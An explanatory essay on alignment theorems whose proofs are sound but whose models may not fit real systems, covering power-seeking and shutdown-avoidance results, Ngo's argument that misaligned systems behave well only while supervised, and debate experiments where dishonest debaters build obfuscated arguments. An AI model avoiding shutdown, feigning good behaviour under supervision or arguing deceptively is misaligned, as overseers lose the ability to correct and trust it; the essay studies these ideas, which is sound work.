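# When an alignment theorem is proved correctly but its model is wrong

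## What is the difference between a wrong proof and a wrong model?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their designers and users intend. In the mathematical part of the field, researchers describe an idealized agent, define precisely what would make it safe or dangerous, and prove that it must, or cannot, behave that way. Well-known results concern whether optimal agents tend to seek power, whether an agent will let people switch it off, and what an agent with unlimited computing power would learn. Other researchers have disputed many of these theorems, but they have seldom found a mistake in a proof. They usually accept the mathematics and argue that it describes something other than the AI systems people worry about.

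### From a question to a theorem and back

A formal argument about AI begins with a question in ordinary language, such as whether a robot will avoid accidents it cannot undo. Somebody then builds a model, which is a set of mathematical objects that stand for the robot, its surroundings and its goal. A theorem is a statement about those objects, and a proof derives it from the stated assumptions. The author or a reader then turns the theorem back into a claim about robots.

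Applied mathematics generally works this way. Bueno and a co-author (2019) divide the application of mathematics to physical laws into much the same stages. Physicists map the structure of a physical domain into a mathematical one, draw inferences there, and interpret the result physically. The middle stage is the *proof step*. The first and last stages, which translate between the physical domain and the mathematics, make up the *modeling step*.

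Anyone with the training can check a proof line by line, but there is no comparable check for a model. The essay *Assuming Nails* illustrates this with a mathematician in a windowless room who, given suitable definitions, could model international exchange rates without ever having seen currency. If the framework is consistent, no work inside it will expose a mismatch between the model and the world, and to find one, someone has to compare the two.

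### A lawnmower with three states

Much of the theory uses a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model with states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. A very small MDP is enough to show what can go wrong.

A robot lawnmower has finished mowing and has to return to its dock. The model has three states: Lawn, Dock and Ditch. Once the mower reaches the Dock or the Ditch, it stays there. From the Lawn, it can take the long way round, which always ends at the Dock, or the short cut, which ends in the Ditch with probability *q* and at the Dock otherwise.

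A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to each state or outcome. Here it gives 10 for reaching the Dock and 0 for the Ditch, and deducts 1 for the battery charge the long way uses. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and an *optimal policy* collects as much expected reward as any policy can. A theorem's *environment class* is the set of environments its proof covers, which here is every lawn with this layout and *q* greater than 0.1.

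The theorem is that in every environment of this class, the only optimal policy is to take the long way, so a mower that follows an optimal policy never ends in the Ditch.

The proof compares the value of each route. The long way is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The short cut is worth 10(1 − *q*), which is less than 9 whenever *q* is greater than 0.1. A policy that sometimes takes each route is worth a weighted average of the two, so it is also worth less than 9.

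The theorem is true. It can still be false of a mower in somebody's garden:

- The agent is unskilled. Training has left the mower taking the short cut one time in five, and on a lawn where *q* is 0.3 it ends in the ditch on 6% of its trips.
- The model lacks an action. The real mower can also drive through the flower bed, which costs no extra charge and puts it in the ditch one time in twenty. That route is worth 9.5, so the optimal policy takes it.
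- The prior is wrong. A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to hypotheses before it sees evidence. This mower does not know *q*. It gives 90% probability to 0.02 and 10% to 0.3, which averages 0.048, so it values the short cut at 9.52 and takes it. The true value is 0.3.

### Three different errors

Suppose the proof mistakenly had 0.01 where the algebra gives 0.1. The theorem would then be false inside its own model. A lawn with *q* = 0.05 would be a counterexample, since the short cut there is worth 9.5. This kind of error is a *false derivation*. A careful reader can find it without knowing anything about lawnmowers, and correcting the algebra fixes it.

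The three garden failures are cases of a *false assumption*, in which the theorem assumes something that is not true of the target, the real system being studied. Rereading the proof won't reveal the error, because the proof is correct. Finding it requires knowledge of the target, such as knowing about the flower bed. Fixing it requires a different model, which may or may not support a similar theorem.

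Suppose the paper's abstract reads "intelligent machines avoid irreversible mistakes". This is an *overstated conclusion*, because the theorem covers only one layout and only values of *q* above 0.1. When *q* is 0.05, the optimal policy takes the short cut and accepts a one-in-twenty chance of ending up in the ditch. The abstract's claim is therefore false even for optimal agents in the kind of model the paper uses, and a reader can discover this by comparing it with the theorem.

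An established complaint in finance concerns models that combine a false assumption with an overstated conclusion. Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, calls a model a chameleon when its assumptions have dubious connections to the real world but people still apply its conclusions to the economy without enough criticism. He partly blames the idea that nobody should judge a model by its assumptions. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes Pfleiderer's account of how the process starts with a "bookshelf model", whose terms seem to have some relation to reality and whose assumptions are not so odd that readers dismiss them at once. Careless citation can then turn it into a chameleon by shortening "Under assumptions A, B and C, X follows" to "X". If the original author wrote nothing false, the error belongs to whoever dropped the conditions.

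### When a false assumption does no harm

Every model contains *idealizations*, assumptions that its authors know are false of real systems but make to keep the mathematics tractable, so a false assumption is not by itself an objection to a model. The economist Solow wrote in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956) that "all theory depends on assumptions which are not quite true." He thought the skill lies in choosing simplifications that the results are not very sensitive to. He called an assumption crucial if the conclusions depend on it sensitively, and said that crucial assumptions should be reasonably realistic.

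Solow's own paper gives an example. In the Harrod-Domar model of economic growth, even in the long run an economy balances on a knife-edge, and a small slip in saving or labor-force growth brings growing unemployment or prolonged inflation. Solow traced this conclusion to the assumption that production combines capital and labor in fixed proportions. Let *r* be capital per worker, *s* the share of output that people save, *n* the growth rate of the labor force, and *f*(*r*) output per worker. Then *r* changes at the rate *s f*(*r*) − *nr*. If each unit of output needs exactly *a* units of capital, capital and labor can both stay fully employed only when *s*/*a* happens to equal *n*. Unemployment grows if *n* is larger, and idle capital accumulates if *n* is smaller. If firms can instead substitute capital for labor along a standard production curve, the knife-edge disappears, because *r*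 settles at a stable value whatever *s* and *n* are. Solow also considered substitution within limits, where the economy can balance over a range of labor-force growth rates, and wider limits give a wider range.

Hansen (2016) presents this alongside a later definition by the economist Dani Rodrik, who calls an assumption critical if making it arguably more realistic would substantively change the conclusion. Hansen adds, following a footnote of Solow's, that whether an assumption is critical depends on the question being asked. Solow's example is transport costs, which are negligible in Ricardo's theory of trade but vital in von Thünen's work on the location of economic activity.

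The same test works on the lawnmower. The model assumes that the long way never fails. If it instead fails with probability *e*, ending in the Ditch, the long way is still the better choice whenever *q* exceeds 0.1 + *e*, and "never ends in the Ditch" becomes "ends there with probability *e*". When *e* is small, these changes are small, and the idealization is harmless except on lawns where *q* is only slightly above 0.1.

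The result is more sensitive to the assumption that the mower is optimal, but how sensitive depends on the lawn. Where *q* is 0.11, the result depends entirely on exact optimality. The short cut is worth 8.9 against 9 for the long way, so a mower that earns within about 1% of the maximum reward may take the short cut every time and end in the ditch on 11% of its trips. Where *q* is 0.3, the assumption hardly matters, because the short cut is worth only 7 and the same mower has to go the long way almost always.

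John Wentworth, in *Don't Get Distracted by the Boilerplate*, thinks critics often attack assumptions that serve only to keep a theorem simple. According to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, one of his examples, an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function. One axiom, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Critics find this unrealistic. Wentworth replies that completeness keeps the mathematics clean, and that the core of the argument holds without it: an agent with no utility function over some neighborhood of possible situations can be exploited within that neighborhood.

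A commenter objected that the two sides disagree about whether the weaker version survives. The strong version has a proof that anybody can look up, while the weak version usually has only a loose argument. Later in the thread, another participant looked at a 1962 paper in which Robert Aumann worked out utility theory without the completeness axiom. The participant found that the main thing lost was the uniqueness of the utility function, and counted the paper in Wentworth's favor. Wentworth may well have been right about that axiom, but it took Aumann's mathematics to make the case. Until somebody has done such work, the claim that an assumption is boilerplate is only a conjecture.

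Even a robust theorem can fail to apply in the cases that matter. Under Aumann's agreement theorem, ideally rational people who start from the same prior and know each other's estimates cannot keep disagreeing. One of Wentworth's commenters said the theorem was robust to small changes but absent from real life. Another replied that it applies whenever someone learns a fact from an honest person. A third agreed but pointed out that it fails across deep ideological divides, where people do not trust each other and agreement would be philosophically significant.

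### Why prove theorems about AI at all?

A writer who posts as Cinera made the case for formal results in *a brief case for theorems*, and a long debate followed on alignment research forums. Defenders of formal results start from the premise that a safety argument for a very powerful system has to hold when the system becomes more capable, when it meets situations unlike its training, and preferably when it builds successors. Tests on existing systems do not obviously show that an argument will hold under those conditions. A theorem can show this if its preconditions describe the real world, which the defenders admit is not a trivial requirement.

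They believe they can meet it by choosing the preconditions well. They plan to start with minimal preconditions that hold in our universe, prove what follows, check it against experiment, and then tighten the preconditions to get stronger guarantees. Their best precedent is computer science, where several equally powerful models of computation describe what machines can compute, and the analysis of algorithms carries over to physical computers with minor adjustments. On this view, if reality violates a theorem's preconditions, the fault lies in the choice of preconditions and not in theorems in general.

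Critics reply with a story in which a team proves that its training process will produce a corrigible AI, one that accepts correction and shutdown, and a proof checker accepts every line. The proof describes training by differential equations, as if the system changed in infinitely small steps, but real training takes steps of finite size. Midway through training there is a saddle point, where a tiny displacement decides which of two directions training takes next, and the real system goes in the direction the proof didn't predict. The critics consider this particular accident unlikely, and add others that would each break an assumption the team never thought to write down: rounding in computer arithmetic, bit flips in memory, and a contractor running part of the training schedule in the wrong order.

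In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker similarly argues that treating a computer's floating-point numbers as real numbers makes conclusions about a machine-learning system irrelevant, and that reality is partly unknown anyway. The defenders think the same sort of gap needs only a minor adjustment. Both sides may be right about their own examples, since rounding rarely matters to the analysis of a sorting algorithm but can matter a great deal to a process that passes near a saddle point.

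One participant in the forum argument pointed out that a theorem of the form "if X, then this system is safe" justifies at least as much confidence in safety as one has in X, so it is useful when X is more credible than safety was beforehand. Even an inexact X may be enough, since a proof of corrigibility in a world of Newtonian physics could still be good evidence about a quantum world. But the bound weakens quickly as X includes more assumptions. Ten independent assumptions that are each 95% likely to hold have about a 60% chance of all being true. X also has to include the assumption that the real system is an instance of the model. The critics expect the unlisted failures to occur there, and nobody has a good way to assign that assumption a probability.

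Part of the disagreement is about how many attempts people will get. Some critics would put the effort into arranging many low-stakes failures to learn from, because they expect something unforeseen to happen whatever anyone has proved. Defenders accept that theorems matter more when there may be only one or a few tries than when there is plenty of data and time to iterate. A commenter on Cinera's post doubts that proof is an option for current systems, because useful proofs about deep learning are rarely tractable. Another commenter thinks much of the value comes before any proof exists, from articulating the theorem, which can be most of the work and depends heavily on human judgment and natural language.

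## Does a theorem about optimal agents apply to trained ones?

In the lawnmower model, whether the mower was optimal mattered a great deal on some lawns and hardly at all on others. A dispute over the *power-seeking theorems* is about the same assumption, that the agent is optimal. These theorems describe what an optimal agent would do under most of the goals it might have. Their main author, Alexander Turner, defended them against a critic and later decided that the critic had been right about optimal agents.

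The theorems grew out of an informal argument by Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell that a highly intelligent agent would tend to seek power whatever its final goal, because staying switched on and controlling resources help with almost any goal. Researchers call this idea *instrumental convergence*. Skeptics replied that the worry projected human drives onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the question by proving what optimal policies usually do in a Markov decision process. They treated an optimal policy as a reasonable formal stand-in for a highly intelligent agent, and expected later work to extend the theory to the policies that real systems learn.

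### Power, and what "most" means

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by how well an agent could do, on average, if someone handed it a reward function at random. Later rewards count for less: a reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts for γ^*t* of its face value, where the *discount rate* γ is a number between 0 and 1. The optimal value *V\**(*s*) of a state *s* is the most discounted reward that any policy can collect from there. With *R*(*s*) for the reward of *s* itself, the definition is

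POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average, over reward functions, of [*V\**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

The subtraction leaves out the reward for being in the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there and collects the same reward *r* at every step, so *V\** is *r*/(1 − γ). The formula then reduces to *r*, which averages 1/2. If an agent can instead either stay in its current state or move permanently to a second one, it will pick the state with the higher reward. Its power is then the average of the larger of two random numbers, which is 2/3.

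These figures depend on how likely each reward function is. If all the reward is on the shutdown state, that state has the most power. Turner and colleagues get around this by comparing each reward function with those made by assigning the same values to the states in every possible order. They call the resulting set an *orbit*. A comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members agree with it as disagree. They treat probability distributions over reward functions the same way. Whether this is a useful sense of "most" is a separate dispute.

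"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves two main results. First, a state with more options has more power for most distributions over reward functions. Second, an action that keeps more options open tends to lead to more power and to be optimal. Both results require the environment to have a symmetry. Some relabeling of the states must turn the futures available with fewer options into a copy of some of the futures available with more.

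Both results hold at every discount rate, but few environments have the exact symmetry they require. Turner and colleagues therefore add a theorem for agents that maximize average reward over unlimited time. Only where the agent ends up affects this average. Shutdown is a single destination, and an agent that stays on can usually reach several, so most reward functions favor staying on. In Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player. If the rules stay the same but the rewards for the game's states can be anything, avoiding immediate death is optimal for most reward functions.

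An action can lead to more power without being optimal, so the second result is not true by definition. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one move gives access to three end states and another to two. With uniform random rewards, the first move leads to power of 3/4 and the second to 2/3. The second move is still optimal two times out of three, because the first is usually a detour.

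### Counting the six cases

A small example shows where the majority comes from. On its first move, an agent can wait or go to Off, where it stays. If it waits, it then moves to Left or Right and stays there. The agent receives its end state's reward at every step it spends there and nothing for waiting, and the discount factor γ is close to 1. The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three end states in six ways.

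| Off | Left | Right | Best end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Left |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Shutdown is best in two of the six rows. The general proof works by swapping rewards. In either row where Off is best, swapping the rewards of Off and Left makes Left best, and swapping those of Off and Right makes Right best. Each row that favors shutdown therefore yields two that favor staying on. If the agent had nine end states to choose from after waiting, shutdown would be best in one case in ten.

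The discount rate matters because the rewards for Left and Right start one step later than the reward for Off. If γ is 0.4, a reward of 10 that starts a step later is worth the same as a reward of 4 that starts now. Shutdown is then also optimal in the two rows where Off gives a reward of 5, which raises the number of rows where it is optimal from two of six to four.

The table lists what is best for the agent. It predicts what an agent will do only if the agent finds and takes the best move, and its goal is one of the reward functions in the table. Critics challenged both requirements.

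### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, told Turner in a forum exchange that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. He asked what the optimal policy for a human would be, meaning the best arrangement of neurons for reproductive fitness. A person with that brain would probably be born knowing arbitrarily large amounts of information, which is irrelevant to predicting how actual people behave.

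Turner replied that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, so knowing what the optimum looks like is useful. He added that it made sense to start with optimal agents because a theory of nearly optimal ones would be harder. Ngo pointed out that almost none of the nontrivial convergence results hold once a neural network has to generalize across situations, as it does in any system people care about. He also denied that the optimal case has to come first. He said he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy in the video game StarCraft, but could still make useful claims about AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, such as that it would not take over the world.

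Turner compared his model to the physicist's spherical cow, a crude first approximation that one can refine. Ngo thought the model approximated something else. Finding the optimal policy for an environment like the real world would take infinite computing power, and he compared such policies to a cheat sheet, which happens to resemble skill in very simple cases.

Turner granted that some conclusions about optimal agents are worthless. If the laws of physics gave godlike power to anyone who carried out some convoluted series of actions, most optimal agents would carry it out at once, but nobody should expect a real agent to. He thought shutdown was different. For most goals, people can easily think of a better plan than dying, so a very intelligent agent could too, even if it were far from optimal. On this view, shutdown resembles the lawn where *q* was 0.3, because the good move is so much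 better than the bad one that a fairly competent agent will choose it.

That may hold for many shutdown decisions, but Turner and colleagues give an example in an appendix where optimality is essential. An agent can enter one of two rooms. The left room leads to two end states, and half of the available actions lead to each. The right room leads to three, but two of them can each be reached by only one action, and the number of available actions has ten billion zeros. With uniform random rewards, an optimal agent has more power in the right room (3/4) than in the left (2/3). An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly find only one of the right room's three end states, so its power there is 1/2, less than in the left room.

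Ngo's last objection was that instrumental convergence concerns the goals an agent has learned by the time people use it, which may be very different from its reward function. Neural networks might be good at producing agents that follow rules but bad at producing agents that plan toward outcomes. In that case, agents trained on almost any reward function would do well in training without ever seeking power. Turner agreed that this point was important but remained highly skeptical that his theory made anyone's reasoning worse.

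Turner later added a note to the thread saying that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies, and that failing to listen to him was a serious error that had greatly reduced the impact of Turner's own work. He still thought the theorems were informative about agents that plan using an internal utility function.

Ngo had not rejected the conclusion that AI systems might seek power. His paper *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues for it without relying on optimal policies. It starts from the prediction that very capable systems will develop broad, misaligned goals during training. Many such goals give a system reason to seek power. A system with one of these goals would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalize bad behavior. It would therefore earn high reward, which would reinforce the goal. This argument is not a theorem, and it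 depends on empirical guesses about what training produces, but those guesses are about trained networks, which are the systems in question.

### Is reward what a trained agent pursues?

Turner had doubts about maximization before he wrote his note. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he drew on the power-seeking paper to argue that maximizing an objective was an unnatural frame for getting the properties people want from a transformative AI. His 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* went further, arguing that reinforcement learning, which trains agents with rewards, does not generally produce agents that care about reward.

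His argument rests on what reward does during training. In the family of algorithms called policy-gradient methods, a network tries an action, and the algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters to make that action more or less likely in similar situations. The simplest version changes the parameters in proportion to

reward × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*),

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network gives to action *a* in state *s*, and ∇ is the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm fastest. Reward determines how large the adjustment is. The network does not have to represent reward, or aim at it, for any of this to work.

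Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, an agent rewarded for eating pizza would qualify only if it reliably chose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. He argues that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents that value reward primarily and for its own sake.

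If he is right, the power-seeking theorems have a problem that better training cannot remove. An agent could pursue its goal perfectly and the theorems would still not apply to it, because its goal is not the reward function. The reward functions that the theorems count would then be training signals, and someone would still have to explain how training signals turn into goals.

Other researchers thought the essay claimed too much. One commenter complained that such posts treat policy-gradient methods as all of reinforcement learning and dismiss systems like AlphaZero, a game-playing program that plans by searching ahead, as annoying exceptions. In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay's claims to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. Another commenter preferred to ask separately what the training algorithm optimizes and what the trained policy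 optimizes, and expected most reinforcement learning researchers to give sensible answers to those questions.

Turner has since said that the 2019 paper makes the mistake of treating reward as the agent's target "super strongly", but that he has added disclaimers and the updated version is at least passable in this respect. Turner and colleagues also caution in the paper that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. A page earlier, though, they write that agents which maximize average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if physically possible. That sentence is about optimal agents, and a reader who forgets this will draw too strong a conclusion.

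### Replacing optimality with retargetability

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. The table of six cases suggests why they could. An agent that always picks the worst end state also goes to Off in two of the six cases, the ones in which Off has a reward of 0. An agent that picks an end state at random goes to Off a third of the time. Both agents usually end up somewhere other than Off because there are two alternatives to it.

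They replace optimality with *retargetability*. Let θ be a setting that steers the agent, such as its utility function, and let *A* and *B* be two sets of outcomes. The agent's decision procedure is retargetable from *A* to *B* if some fixed rearrangement of θ turns every setting that favors *A* into one that favors *B*. It is *n*-retargetable if *n* such rearrangements exist, all produce settings that the model allows, and no two ever produce the same setting.

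The theorem is that if a procedure is *n*-retargetable from *A* to *B*, then in every orbit at least *n* times as many settings favor *B* as favor *A*. The proof is again a count. Each of the *n* rearrangements turns the group of settings in an orbit that favor *A* into an equally large group that favors *B*, and these *n* groups do not overlap. In the table, *A* is Off, *B* is Left or Right, and *n* is 2.

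The theorem covers many kinds of agent, including satisficers, which pick at random from the options that are good enough, and agents that usually choose better options but sometimes make mistakes. It does not cover a procedure that goes to Off regardless of its settings.

Retargetability requires the agent to be able to bring about the outcomes in *B*. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. A Pac-Man player that picks a random end state and knows how to get there will usually have to survive for a long time, while one that presses buttons at random soon dies.

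Turner and Tadepalli apply this to trained agents with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items. They consider training algorithms that reward the player for the items it holds at the end, and ask whether changing the items' values would lead the trained agent to leave the first room. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the room under any set of values, so it is not retargetable in this respect. An algorithm that could explore a few rooms further would be retargetable. If some set of values led its agent to stay in the first room for a key, swapping the values of the key and a sword kept elsewhere would send the agent after the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm built for games like this, to be even more retargetable.

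The analysis of the game is semi-formal, and its extension to future AI systems is openly speculative. Turner and Tadepalli suppose that a highly capable agent may pursue goals it represents internally, and that different rewards in training would give it different goals. If both are true, the reward function could serve as the setting θ. In a footnote, they acknowledge Turner's point about reward and say they use "reward function" loosely to describe a trained agent's goals. The theorem no longer needs an optimal agent, but applying it to a trained one depends on a claim about how reward shapes goals, for which the theorem provides no evidence.

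### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to model that link. They start from the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function that makes the agent's behavior in training optimal. They illustrate it with CoinRun, a video game whose training levels always have a coin at the far end. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit the agent's behavior, so both are in the set. When researchers moved the coin, a trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

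Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal from this set at random. The agent then arrives in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Neither the shutdown state nor any state the agent can reach by carrying on occurred in training, so swapping these states' rewards gives another goal that fits the training data equally well.

The proof swaps the rewards of the shutdown state and a state the agent can visit repeatedly. If shutdown is best under the learned goal, the swap gives the high reward to the other state, and shutdown is no longer best. This works for any state whose discounted visits add up to more than one. If there are *n* such states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals. The condition is easy to meet when the agent is patient. At γ = 0.9, it holds for any state that the agent can reach within 22 steps and then stay in.

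Krakovna and Kramar end with a list of simplifying assumptions they would like others to relax. They assume that the agent learns a goal, that training selects this goal at random from the compatible set, that the discount rate is high, and that no training state is reachable from the new situation. They also assume nonnegative rewards and finite sets of states and actions.

The proof also relies heavily on two assumptions that are not on the list. One is that the agent acts optimally, choosing the best action for its learned goal even in a situation it has never met. The critics' original complaint therefore still applies, but to the learned goal instead of the training reward.

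The other concerns how often an agent is rewarded for shutting down. In the model of Turner and colleagues, an agent that has shut down collects the reward for that state at every later step. Krakovna and Kramar let it collect the reward only once. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the agent's goal gives a reward of 10 for being off and 1 for being in some other state where it can stay. If the agent collects the shutdown reward once, shutting down is worth 10 and staying on is worth 100, so it stays on. If it collects the reward at every step, shutting down is worth 1,000, so it shuts down. Which version is right depends on what a trained agent would care about, which the proof cannot establish.

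The theorem also leaves out the obvious precaution of including shutdown in training. The shutdown state's reward would then affect which goals fit the training data, and the swapped goal might no longer be one of them. The result is most relevant to an agent that has never encountered anything like shutdown.

A later philosophical paper, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), considers both repairs alongside the original theorems. It concludes that results that depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment can give only limited support to instrumental convergence, since Bostrom meant the thesis to cover a wide range of goals and situations. It also argues that convergence results are more likely to predict what agents do when they can expect a chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

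### What Turner still defends

Turner still endorses some of the theory. When he announced the paper with Tadepalli, he called the theorems "really cool" and said he was still proud of the first paper, which he considered well written within its scope. He thought the second paper, unlike the first, had a real chance of applying to realistic agents and training processes. He considers it informative about the default incentives of decision-makers that care about things in the world, such as one that chooses between plans by how many diamonds each would produce.

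He has become harsher about using the theorems as evidence that AI is dangerous. In a later memo, he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", having written two papers of them, and said that the idea of agents as reward maximizers had led him to misdirect thousands of hours. In the memo, he argued against the claim that ordinary training will produce scheming AI systems by accident. He explicitly excluded systems deliberately trained to be agentic and autonomous, and he listed people turning AI into agents and giving them large projects among his worries. The retargetability theorem's assumption that a system pursues outcomes is also easiest to defend for such systems.

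## What happens when a theorem assumes unlimited computing power?

The power-seeking theorems assumed an agent that always finds its best action. The main theorem about debate assumes the same of two agents arguing with each other, and finding the best move in an argument can take more computing power than any machine has. Debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In the game described in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and each system tries only to win. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which would make telling the truth the best way to win. Irving and colleagues said that whether this claim holds is an empirical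 question, and that the answer could differ from one setting to another.

### The 2018 theorem

To study the game mathematically, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power. They proved that if both debaters play optimally, such a judge can decide any question in *PSPACE*, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes questions that would take exponentially many steps to work out directly.

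The proof is short because it relies mostly on a textbook result. Any PSPACE question can be rewritten in the form "is there a first statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement such that, for every reply to that, and so on, the judge says yes?" This is the same as asking whether the first debater has a winning strategy.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and answers four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows the second figure is wrong and challenges it. Alice then splits that range, and after four rounds she is defending the claim that 15 is prime, which the judge can check.

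For numbers up to 200 bits long, the debate takes only 200 rounds. But Bob has to know which half Alice miscounted, and the best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite needs about 2^100 steps for a range of that size. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would take about 40,000 years. The judge's work is easy because the debaters do all the hard computation, and the theorem sets no limit on how much they can do.

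Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only" and wrote that debate with humans and machine learning would need extensive testing and analysis before anyone could trust it. Their experiment used an image classifier as the judge. When two agents competed to show it six pixels of a handwritten digit, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Testing debate with people

A team at OpenAI began testing the idea on people in 2019, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. Two people who understood a physics problem well stood in for the AI systems. One honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one before a non-expert judge. The debaters were mostly people working on or with the project, and paid contractors. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the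 judge must say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate.

The first debates, in free text, did not work reliably, even when bright, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. The team then structured the debates so that each round narrowed the dispute to a single claim, but dishonest debaters exploited ambiguity. One argued that an iceberg's displacement increases when trapped air escapes, and counted the air as part of the iceberg or left it out depending on which step was being challenged.

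To address this, the team introduced *cross-examination*, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know which step is now in dispute. In the theoretical model, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP. It also seemed to help in practice.

Barnes and Christiano report a harder problem in *Debate update*: a dishonest debater could often make an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, so some step must be bad, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being the bad one.

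In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it would help support the wrong answer. The debater repeats this many times. If a wrong answer rests on ten independent subclaims, the chance that all ten are true is about one in a thousand, but the debater need not know which are false. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, the method worked on every physics question they had been studying.

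A simple version uses RSA-2048, a number built to be hard to factor. A primality test quickly shows that it is composite. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, because it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. One of these last two claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would fool a judge for long, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. The physics arguments had no similar feature that would expose the trick.

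Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Some had reached about 30 claims when less than half of the argument was written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a single claim to side with the honest debater. Small doubts about many necessary steps compound, as they do for a theorem with many assumptions. A judge who sees a few sound steps from a long argument therefore can't easily tell whether it is honest or obfuscated.

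### Why the theorem is still true

None of this contradicts the theorem, which covers only optimal play. A debater with unlimited computing power would factor RSA-2048 and point to the false claim, so a debater who can't do that isn't playing optimally.

Nobody on the project had expected debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano explain that they had hoped trained systems would have clever internal representations of hard problems and could unpack just the parts a judge needed to see, which would have made unlimited computing power a harmless idealization. After the experiments, they thought this hope was overly optimistic. They concluded that if the honest debater is bounded, people can essentially trust only conclusions that can be verified with that debater's own computing resources. In complexity theory terms, the guarantee shrinks from PSPACE or NEXP to a much smaller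 class called MA, in which a fast checker that can use randomness verifies a written proof of reasonable length. Debate then adds little, because both sides could write out their whole argument for a checker trained to imitate a human.

Irving and others had raised the general worry years before. The experiments showed that people could often build such arguments in ordinary language, on questions not chosen for their cryptographic difficulty.

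### Making honesty affordable

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) made the first repair by requiring the honest debater's strategy to run in polynomial time. It proves that this strategy wins even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The paper represents human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers one question at a time.

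In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, including her predictions of what a human would say at each point that needs judgment. Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the full reasoning takes *T* steps, the honest side needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with *T*. Obfuscation fails because every step is written out in a form that a human could judge, so Bob can go through them one by one.

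Human judgments vary, and small errors in predicting them can add up over a long computation. The theorem for this case therefore assumes that the computation is *K-Lipschitz*, which means that if the probabilities of the human answers shift by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *K*δ. The number of human judgments grows with *K*², so the protocol saves human effort only if *K* is small compared with the square root of *T*. For an arbitrary computation, *K* can be as large as *T*. Even *K* = 1 requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question with the constants printed in the protocol, though constants in such proofs are usually far from the best possible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalized this theorem in Lean 4, a proof checker, with somewhat different constants. The checker can verify that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but it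 can't measure *K* for a real task.

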